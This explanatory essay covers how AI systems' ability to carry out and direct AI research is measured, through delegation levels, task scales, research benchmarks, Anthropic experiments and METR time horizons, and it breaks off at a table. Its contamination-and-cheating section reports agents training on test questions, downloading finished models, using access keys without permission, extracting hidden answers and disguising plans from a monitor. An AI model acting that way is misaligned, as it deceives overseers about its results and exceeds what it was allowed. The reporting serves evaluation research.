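# Measuring how far AI systems can take on and direct research

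## What it means to hand research to an AI system

Delegating research to an AI system means giving it a research task and some freedom in how to carry it out. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how this recent practice developed at the company. Until 2023, staff wrote their own code and documents. From 2023, they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the output into text editors. From 2025, AI systems wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes entire files, and by mid-2026 they were also running the code and delegating hours of work to other AI systems.

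Most attempts to measure this change concern research on AI itself, partly because AI laboratories were early and heavy users of their own systems, and partly because an AI system that speeds up AI research helps to build its own successor. Some observers think the present use of AI is the beginning of the "intelligence explosion" that the computer scientist I. J. Good described in 1964. Others think it is more like the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop in July 2025 to explore that disagreement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants differed widely on how likely an intelligence explosion is, but broadly agreed that one is possible. It also concludes that the existing evidence, including benchmarks, is too limited to measure or forecast progress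 in automating AI research.

An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor and a computer cluster. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it those tools, a memory and its instructions. The same model can do better or worse in a different scaffold, so a test result measures the two together. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model the code of a real open-source project and a real bug report, then runs the project's own tests on the model's fix. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Anthropic points out that this often happens below 100%, because some of the questions are ambiguous or unsolvable.

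SWE-bench tasks are verifiable, meaning that a program can score the result against a metric fixed beforehand. Much research work can't be scored this way, so researchers often use a judge model, an AI model that rates the work or records of another. Toner and colleagues say this technique is already used at massive scale, for purposes such as filtering training data and grading solutions.

### Three levels of instruction

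Anthropic describes how the tasks it gives its employees change as they gain experience, and then places Claude on the same scale. A newcomer is told what to do: "The export button isn't working, please fix it." Someone with more experience gets a goal and has to find the approach: "Investigate why the network slows down under heavy load." The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on: "What should the team build next quarter?" We call these a specified task, an open goal and a problem choice.

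A single research project can sit at any of the three levels. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. If this were given to an AI system as a specified task, the instruction might be to train the strong model on the weak model's answers with particular settings and report its accuracy on a particular test. The person has already chosen the method, data and measure, so the system only has to carry out the work correctly.

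If the task is given as an open goal, the person sets a floor (how well the weak supervisor does alone) and a ceiling (how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers), and asks the agent to close as much of the gap as it can. The agent now has to propose hypotheses, decide which to test, interpret the results and drop approaches that fail. If the task is given as a problem choice, the person would say only that some computing power is available for safety research, and ask what to do with it. The agent would have to conclude that studying supervision by weaker models is a better use of that computing power than the alternatives, and then come up with the floor and ceiling needed to tell whether the work succeeded.

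Anthropic gave its agents an open-ended goal. The agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic calls direction-setting the only meaningful role that people played. This is fair, but direction-setting included turning a vague worry about supervision into a gap between two numbers. That step was a good part of the research, and it made the rest suitable for agents.

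Open-ended goals also vary. With each model release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude is free to choose the method, but the result is scored on speed. In another case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the cluster, and Claude tried one setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Nobody had written a metric for that in advance. When Anthropic reports on its most open-ended tasks, it means problems like this one, where the engineer is unsure what the answer looks like. Other people call any task open-ended if it leaves the method open, but a success rate on tasks like speeding up code is weak evidence of how well a system handles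 problems like the crash.

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could find a method for an underspecified problem and could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but still fell well short of them at choosing goals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's "automated research intern" as a system for well-defined research tasks under human direction, so by definition people choose the problems.

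### Two meanings of delegation

People use "delegating research" to mean two things. A person may give an AI system more abstract instructions than before, moving from specified tasks towards letting it choose the problem. Or an AI system may give instructions to other agents. Both have grown, and figures often mix them. OpenAI tracks the share of its researchers who run four or more agent sessions at once. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, the count includes both the agents a researcher launches and the sub-agents those agents launch. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at a time and over a tenth were running at least sixteen, as the Russian technology site ixbt reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A researcher counted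 as running sixteen agents may have instructed each of them, or may have instructed one agent that split the job among fifteen others, and these figures don't distinguish the two cases.

Either kind of delegation can occur without the other. An agent that has to test a model on forty data sets may start forty sub-agents and give each an exact instruction, directing them without making any important choices itself. A lone agent can spend a day on an open goal without starting any sub-agents. In the weak-supervision project, the agents cooperated by sharing their findings with others working in parallel, which requires no agent to be in charge. Directing others well takes abilities that none of these cases need: dividing a vague job sensibly, writing instructions that another agent can follow, and noticing when a returned result is wrong.

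### Epoch AI's task list and automation scale

A claim that AI does half of a laboratory's research means little without a list of what that research involves. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI, is a first attempt at such a list. They criticize forecasters for extending whatever trends are easiest to measure, such as the computing power used in training or the length of the tasks that models can complete. They argue that fine-tuning a small model is very different from keeping five projects coordinated in a huge codebase with no clear test of success.

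Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 US occupations down into tasks. The closest occupation to a researcher at a leading AI laboratory is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first of its fifteen tasks is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Nearly everything such a researcher does fits that description, so an AI system that fixes a bug and one that plans a training run would both count as helping with the same task.

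Epoch AI therefore drew up more than sixty narrower tasks from a literature review and brainstorming, and grouped them into six phases. Envisioning's glossary entry *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists the phases as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. For the weak-supervision project, deciding means picking the question, designing means planning the experiments, and building covers the code and the data. The last three phases are running the experiments, analysing the results and telling others about them.

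Each phase has its own inputs and outputs and is divided into smaller tasks. The "Run" phase, for example, might start with a finished benchmark and its supporting software and produce a set of results. It covers monitoring training runs and restoring them when they go wrong, maintaining large hardware clusters, and keeping the systems that serve models to users stable. The breakdown separates parts of a task that AI might plausibly take over at very different times. It divides tasks even more finely when they call for "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about such tasks.

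The phases grew out of Epoch AI's earlier *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, in which eight researchers described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Coming up with hypotheses is quick and implementing them is slow, but both are crucial. An AI system that took over all the implementation would therefore take over most of the hours, but perhaps much less of what decides whether the research succeeds. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and give little attention to producing and ranking research ideas. A rising coding score is thus evidence about "build" on Epoch AI's list, but provides almost no evidence about "decide".

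The authors rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far they thought current AI automates it.

| Level | The AI's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The whole task |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The same work, done the same way |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3 | "Collaborates, with AI doing large chunks under close human direction" | The "human still makes calls and stitches things together" |
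| 4 | "Leads, completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" | The "human supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" |
| 5 | "Autonomous, end to end with little or no human involvement" | Little or nothing |

The scale describes who does a task, and the levels of instruction describe how much of the thinking the task leaves to them. The same model may reach level 5 on a specified task, such as restarting crashed jobs all night by a fixed procedure, and level 1 on a problem choice task, where it acts as a brainstorming partner.

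Anthropic has since built an index of its own research work on this scale, so the distinction between levels 3 and 4 matters a good deal. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run goes wrong after a restart. The agent works for three hours, rules out the hardware and starts checking the data. The researcher then types one line telling it to check whether the optimiser's saved state loaded. The agent finds the fault there, repairs it, reruns the job and writes a report. This fits level 4, whose definition includes a person who "course-corrects", but it also fits level 3, because the researcher made the decision that solved the problem.

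The right level seems to depend on what the agent would have done without the hint, not on the number of corrections. If the agent would have turned to the optimiser by itself an hour later, level 4 seems right. If it would have kept searching the data indefinitely, then the researcher made the diagnosis and the agent did large chunks of the work around it, which is level 3. A rater who reads the record afterwards has to guess, because they cannot rerun the session without the hint. The rater could split the job, putting diagnosis at level 3 and repair at level 4, but then the share of tasks at each level depends on how finely someone divides the work.

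The same session would get yet another result on Anthropic's measure of session success, in which a Claude judge counts a session as successful only if the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. By that standard the restart job failed, even if a rater following Epoch AI's wording would say that AI led it. A laboratory could therefore report more and more work at level 4 while its staff correct the agents as often as before.

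The top of the scale is also loosely defined. If a person approves every output without reading it, the task is at level 4 in form only. Anthropic also seems to set a higher bar for level 5 than Epoch AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* paraphrases Anthropic's definition as a system that would identify a problem, work out what needed doing, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. Epoch AI's wording would cover an agent that finishes an assigned task alone, without having to choose the problem.

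The authors call their ratings "of course quite subjective" and suggest that internal benchmarks could improve on them. Epoch AI's newsletter carries the post with a notice that it gives only its authors' views. The authors also admit that their list of tasks may become outdated. People write memos to summarise their findings, but AI systems might share findings in some other way, and that task would then disappear without anyone having automated it. AI might also advance through work that looks nothing like present-day research, which a list of human tasks would not capture.

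*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* raises a more basic objection: dividing a big research project into tasks leaves plenty of "dark matter" that fits no category. If so, AI could in principle automate every task on a list and still not be able to do the project. Epoch AI's scale accounts for some of this work, since a task stays at level 3 for as long as a person has to put the pieces together. However, it covers only the work of combining pieces within a listed task, while the essay's objection is mostly about work that falls between tasks.

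### Capability, use, uplift and pace

Even with a perfect task list, we would need to distinguish four quantities. Capability is what a system can do in a test. Use is what people have it do, and how much of it. Uplift is how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it. Pace of progress is how fast a laboratory's models become more capable. Chan and colleagues propose separate metrics for the extent of automation and for AI progress, and they doubt that benchmark gains translate directly into productivity, given the frictions of a real workplace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes a related distinction between the inputs to research (agents, data, labour and computing power), the process of research, and its outputs, which are better models. Under this division, agent use is an input, while pace of progress belongs with the outputs.

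A little arithmetic shows how capability can rise while uplift hardly moves. Take a project of 100 working hours, 60 of them spent writing and running code and 40 spent choosing experiments, interpreting results and reviewing. An agent that makes the coding part ten times faster cuts the project to 46 hours, an uplift of about 2.2. Its successor works twice as fast again, and the project takes 43 hours, an uplift of about 2.3. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction $p$ of the work by a factor $s$, the whole goes faster by

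$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

and with $p = 0.6$ no agent, however fast, can push that beyond 2.5. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports running into it: once Claude was writing most of the code, human review became the new bottleneck.

Use has no such limit. The researcher in the example could set four agents to work on variants of the same code, and agent hours would quadruple while the project still took 43 hours. Uplift can even be negative, and Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed software developers down in some cases. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but for the same reason the company calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

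Uplift and pace can also change independently. Researchers may prepare experiments twice as fast but then wait for the same computer cluster, so the models improve no sooner. A laboratory may also progress faster by buying a larger cluster, with no help from agents. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as quickly as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the response of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, who agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

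OpenAI's figures show the use of agents growing far more than the pace of model improvement. The ixbt article reports an elevenfold rise in agent work, from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, where one agent-workday is eight hours of continuous running. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The two rates cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the gap between them may mean little. They also don't show that the agents were useless, since their work may take months to reach a finished model, and nobody knows how fast OpenAI would have moved without them. But anyone using agent hours to gauge progress would have expected a much larger gap than 2.4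 points a year.

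## Benchmarks that score research tasks automatically

Anyone who can pay for the computing can rerun a benchmark, whereas outsiders can't recount a laboratory's agent hours. Benchmarks measure capability, and most of those for AI research share one design. The agent usually works in a sealed software container with the standard programs installed, so that a missing library isn't mistaken for a lack of research ability. It usually gets some starting code and a budget of time, money or computing power. At the end, a program computes a metric, and the designers compare it with a reference, often a result that human researchers achieved.

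In a typical task from *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), the agent gets code that loads texts from materials science and runs existing methods of tokenization, the step in which a language model cuts text into pieces. The agent has to find a method that scores better on twelve sub-tasks, such as recognising names in the texts and classifying how they relate. It has 12 hours and $10 to spend on calls to a model. A grading script computes the scores, and the agent can run it while working.

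Scores from different tasks are hard to average, since one task may measure accuracy and another an error in some physical unit. Designers therefore often convert each result into a normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{start}}{\text{reference} - \text{start}}$$

An agent's normalised score is 0 if it gets no further than the starting point and 1 if it matches the reference. In PostTrainBench, for example, agents turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. The raw version of one small model, Qwen3-4B, averages 4.52% over seven tests, and its developer's own assistant version averages 44.81%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the raw model's average to 36.48%, which gives a normalised score of (36.48 − 4.52) / (44.81 − 4.52), or about 0.79.

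The score depends on the start and reference values, which designers choose differently. Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's score by that of the published method. Suppose an existing method gets 80 and the published one 84. An agent that only reruns the existing method would score 80/84, or about 0.95, on their measure, but 0 on the formula above if the existing method is the start.

AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning tasks, takes the worst score by any agent as the start and the best published result as the reference. It also replaces each score $s$ with $-\log_{10}|s - s^{\text{opt}}|$, where $s^{\text{opt}}$ is the best possible score (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026, *AI Research Preference Models*). Suppose the worst agent gets 50% of answers right, the best published method 95%, and a new agent 90%. The plain formula gives the new agent 0.89, but the logarithmic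 version gives 0.70, because it gives the same credit for halving the error rate from 10% to 5% as for halving it from 50% to 25%. Interpreting a normalised score of 0.7 therefore requires knowing which benchmark it came from.

### Reproducing a published result

The benchmarks also differ in how much information they give the agent. CORE-Bench, from 2024, gives it nearly everything. In the hardest version, the agent gets a published paper's code, data and README file. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The 45 tasks come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences, and people ran each one beforehand to establish the right answers.

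When CORE-Bench came out, the best agents scored about 20%. In December 2025 its designers declared it solved, at 95%, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The last 53 points of that rise involved no change of model; 36 came from a different scaffold and 17 from corrections to the grading. The team first ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in their own scaffold, where it scored 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and it scored 78%. Checking the remaining answers by hand raised the score to 95%, because the automatic grader had marked eight correct answers wrong and one task depended on a data set that was no longer online.

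The marking errors had been there from the start, but nobody noticed them while agents were failing most tasks for other reasons. The designers had run each task three times and accepted any answer within the range those runs implied. When all three runs gave exactly the same result, the range was a single value, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a mistake.

The designers kept looking for problems, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 tasks with errors and 20 that agents could solve by a shortcut. In some cases, the original researchers had left an output file containing the answer among the code. Early scores could therefore be too low or too high. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and several others scored 97.4%. Two agents also solved all 19 new tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, but with so few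 tasks, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 83%.

Nadgir and colleagues argue that the usual practice of replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one discards useful information, since agents with the same accuracy can differ a great deal in other ways. GPT-5.3-Codex matched a version of GPT-5.4 at about 60% lower cost. GPT-5.4 scored 95% in OpenAI's scaffold and 51% in the designers' own. The team also asked five agents how confident they were in their answers. Their average confidence was 32%, although 93% of their answers were right. None could tell its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance, so anyone delegating such work still has to find the errors without the agent's help.

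Real reproduction is also harder than CORE-Bench. Its designers left out code that took more than 45 minutes to run, and the tasks cover selected results, not whole papers. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) notes that the tasks come from CodeOcean, a site that hosts runnable research code, which favours projects that already work. Reproduction is a prerequisite for original research, as Anthropic says, but on CORE-Bench someone has already had the idea, done the experiment and checked that the code runs.

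PaperBench (2025) is a more demanding test of the same kind. Its tasks start from papers, while CORE-Bench's start from code repositories. Garikaparthi and colleagues put its cost at around $466, compared with $4 for CORE-Bench, which helps explain why people run it less casually.

### Improving a given metric

Other benchmarks specify the metric to improve and let the agent choose the method, which makes them open goals in the sense of the previous section. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list several in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems under time limits. MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, so an agent's entry can be ranked against human entries on a leaderboard.

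PostTrainBench is closer to the work that AI laboratories do. It tests post-training, the phase that turns a base model, which can only continue a text, into an assistant that follows instructions. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, the agent gets a small base model, one H100 graphics processor and ten hours. It gets no starter code or human help and must find its own training data. The score is an average over four base models and seven tests, which range from school mathematics to health questions. The human comparison is the official assistant version of each model, which its developers made without a ten-hour limit.

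*PostTrainBench* (2026), published in March, reported scores of 23.2% for the best agent and 51.1% for the official versions. In the *TrainExplorer* comparison from November, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.48%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 30.77% and the older GPT-5.5 scored 27.48%, against 44.81% for the official version. The March and November scores aren't directly comparable, because the November ones cover only one of the four base models. Still, the agents appear to have closed a good part of the gap with the official versions.

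Performance also varies widely between tests, which the average doesn't show. The model that GPT-5.6 Sol trained scored 93.5% on a test of calling software functions correctly, well above the official version's 84%. But on Arena-Hard, which consists of difficult requests from real users, it scored 13.6%, compared with the official version's 49.2%. The model that Opus 4.8 trained did worse on function calls, at 47%, but better on Arena-Hard, at 37.2%. A few hours of training can probably teach a model the rigid format of a function call, but making it generally helpful takes more. An agent that spends its ten hours on the easier gains may therefore raise its average without having learned to do post-training well.

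Scores on a fixed benchmark also rise because people design systems for it. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that improve results on PostTrainBench by organising the search for data, prescribing a workflow or adding a ready-made skill for generating training examples. RSI-Dojo generates many similar tasks so that a model can learn post-training by practising. Some of this work would help a real laboratory, and some is better suited to the benchmark's conditions of ten hours, one processor and seven known tests. Readers can't tell the two apart from the score alone, so Nadgir and colleagues built their tasks from other scientific fields.

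### Devising a method

On the hardest benchmarks, tuning and rerunning known methods shouldn't be enough to score well. MLS-Bench requires agents to improve the methods behind known machine-learning systems and compares their improvements with the work of human experts. Agents can edit only a narrow part of the code, so that any gain has to come from the method. AIRS-Bench gives an agent a data set, a metric and 24 hours on one processor, but no starting code or test answers.

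ResearchGym is the most direct attempt to test whether an agent can come up with a new idea. Its designers began with 1,387 papers that had won distinctions at leading conferences in 2025, filtered them down to 90 with a language model's help, and picked five by hand. From each paper's code they removed the method the paper had introduced, keeping the data, the older methods and the scoring script. They put the method back once to confirm that it still produced the published result, and had people check that the stripped code contained no hint of it. The agent therefore starts roughly where the paper's authors were before they had their idea, except that it is told that there is something to find and how to measure it.

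An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 made three attempts at each of the five problems. It beat the older methods in only one of the fifteen runs, by 11.5%, and that run also beat the method that the paper's human authors had published. On average, the agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, and its progress levelled off after about nine hours. The designers blame impatience, poor use of time, overconfidence in weak hypotheses and difficulty coordinating parallel experiments.

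A laboratory that could run the agent fifty times and recognise the good result would have gained a publishable method, while a researcher who gave it one problem and waited a day would most likely have gained nothing. If the runs are treated as independent, one success in fifteen is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 1% to 30%. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in their own companies' scaffolds, showed a similar gap between their best and typical results. These are all models from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since, so the scores should count as a baseline rather than the present limit.

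More recent results from AIRS-Bench look much better, but an agent can get much of its score by competently applying methods already in the literature, without discovering anything new. The benchmark's normalised score places an agent's result on a logarithmic scale from the worst agent's result (0) to the best published one (1). Foster and colleagues report an average of 0.684 for an agent that uses Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. The average rose to 0.711 when the agent drafted fifteen changes at a time and chose the most promising one to run, and to 0.729 when it could also run small pilot experiments before choosing. The improved agents also set new records on two tasks.

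### Three experiments with a fixed target

Anthropic has reported three experiments that resemble benchmarks but compare agents with people more closely. In the training-code task from the previous section, Claude rewrites a small training program to run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

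Anthropic cautions that the speed-up multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was and should not be read as a speed-up in real training. It considers the multiple informative only for comparing results on the same task. That seems right for comparisons between models. The comparison with people is looser, because a person reaches 4x in about a working day and might get much further in a month. The result does show that Claude has become extremely good at repeatedly rewriting and timing code when each attempt returns an unambiguous number.

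The weak-to-strong supervision project went further, since the agents had to come up with research ideas. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measure success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model taught by the weak one} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model taught with correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

This is the normalised score again, with the weak model's score as the starting point. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the answers right, and the strong model would get 80% if it learned from correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap, a PGR of 0.5. The best human result in the project was a PGR of 0.23, and the agents' best was 0.97. In this hypothetical example, those would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% of answers right.

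Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, costing about $18,000. The comparison was fairly uneven. Assuming eight-hour days, the two people worked about 112 hours, and they were adjusting existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scorer as often as they liked, so they could in effect tune against the test set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. That probably inflates the 0.97, though it seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

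The more serious question is whether the agents found anything of general use. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their best method, found on chat-preference data, recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The next best recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. The team then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the top-scoring method may not have been tested on Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were found on, and such a method can score very high without advancing the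 field much.

The August study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) guards against this more carefully. Its agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into harmful answers. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about half an hour of training on one processor, and the agents could read each other's results.

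Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and for each benchmark the agents saw the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that they had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing one narrow symptom. For example, closing 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks gives a score of 0.27, compared with an ordinary average of 0.33, and closing none of the gap on any one benchmark gives a score of zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

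For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up when another AI system questioned the models over several turns. When agents had only one benchmark to work with, the improvement didn't generalise, which suggests that the gains generalised in large part because the agents had a variety of measures.

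For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing them tested, while the agents could revise theirs after each result, so Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison.

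They also point out that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scores, which biases it upwards. As a rough calculation, if 150 methods were all equally good and each measurement had a random error of two points, the best one would look about five points better than it was. Still, on three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, and measurement error of that size can't account for the agents' success there. The study shows that trying 150 things and measuring each one works better than thinking hard and trying once, but it doesn't compare the agents with human researchers who could also iterate.

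Chen and colleagues also gave some agents a human idea to start from, and these did no better than agents that chose their own direction. In the earlier project, giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point helped a lot, because otherwise they all settled on similar ideas. The August study found no such benefit from giving five agents five different human ideas, and agents that explored more widely didn't score better. The reason for the difference is unclear, but it may matter that the earlier starting points were vague, whereas the August agents had to implement specific ideas faithfully before they could change them.

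The last experiment in the August study is relevant to the transfer problem. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This model is much more realistic than the small ones, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit. The score therefore shows that Sonnet 5 could get a model to do well on the audit, not that the model was nearly as safe as the released version.

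In every one of these cases, people had decided what to improve and had built a way to score attempts within minutes or hours. Agents now do very well under these conditions. It is fair to conclude from the scores that they can carry out research towards a measurable goal that someone else has set, but not that they could have set the goal themselves. Anthropic says that it deliberately chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and that most alignment problems are less neat. Kirgis and colleagues add that improving a metric gives an agent no practice in deciding what evidence would settle a question, or in seeing that an approach has failed and starting again. Wen and colleagues conclude that the scarce skill in alignment research is now designing evaluations on which agents can improve their scores without overfitting.

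### Contamination and cheating

An agent can also get a high score without doing the research if the answer was in its training data, a problem called contamination. ResearchGym uses papers from 2025 because the models it tested had probably finished training before those papers appeared. A newer model may well have been trained on the methods that the designers removed, in which case the same five tasks would test recall. CORE-Bench's designers kept back a second set of papers for use once agents passed 80%, but those papers are also public, and only the selection is secret. Unpublished work offers better protection. Kirgis and colleagues use it in their "shadow evaluations", in which researchers grade an agent's attempt at the question they studied in their own forthcoming paper.

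Agents also exploit the scorer. On PostTrainBench, some trained their model on the test questions, and others downloaded a finished assistant instead of making one. Some found access keys and used them without permission to generate training data. In the weak-to-strong project, agents worked out how to extract the hidden answers. Each test question had two possible answers, so an agent could change one prediction, resubmit and see whether the score went up. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of. Wen and colleagues write that none of them had foreseen these tricks, and that limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed as few as about ten over hundreds of hours.

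Chen and colleagues took more precautions against cheating. Agents had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing any result, and a monitoring model compared the paper with the code before letting the code run. A separate program did the scoring, and the operating system blocked agents from reading the hidden data. A later review still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the figure includes only the cheating that the reviewer caught, and the reviewer was the same model as the agents. Garikaparthi and colleagues tested their own inspection program by planting known cheats, which gives some idea of what such a reviewer misses.

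Fresh test data is the standard safeguard against these tricks, but it doesn't catch all of them. In the weak-to-strong project, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and had the strong model pick it without consulting the weak one. Wen and colleagues had set aside harder problems to catch methods that didn't generalise, but such shortcuts worked on those problems too.

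## Measuring how long a task an AI system can complete

Normalised scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable. METR puts its tasks on a common scale, the time skilled people take to do them, and looks for the length at which a model starts to fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the method. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The measure has strongly influenced forecasts. Epoch AI notes that the AI 2027 scenario extended the trend in time horizons to predict when AI systems would become "superhuman coders", on the way to automating AI research.

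A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often take it to mean how long the agent can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a task that takes a person two hours in well under an hour.

### From human times to a horizon

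METR's current public suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks drawn from RE-Bench, the larger HCAST collection and a set of short software tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded.

METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian, put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the times for the successful ones, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. METR had no valid measurements for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate for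 those.

METR then runs the model six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people time $t$. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, $\alpha$ reflects how capable the model is, and $\beta$ is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Solving for the length at which the success rate is $q$ gives the horizon:

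$$t_q = 2^{\left(\alpha - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

At a 50% success rate, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At 80%, the odds are four to one, and $\ln 4$ is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is $1.39/\beta$ doublings shorter than the 50% one. For a model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope $\beta$ of 0.6, the difference is 2.3 doublings, or a factor of about five, so the 80% horizon is 48 minutes.

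The gap is about as large for real models. When GPT-5 came out, METR gave it a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A horizon quoted without its success rate can therefore be misread by a factor of five.

### The trend since 2023

METR (2026) published the first five estimates below in January, when it introduced the current suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, so the January values are no longer exact.

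| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
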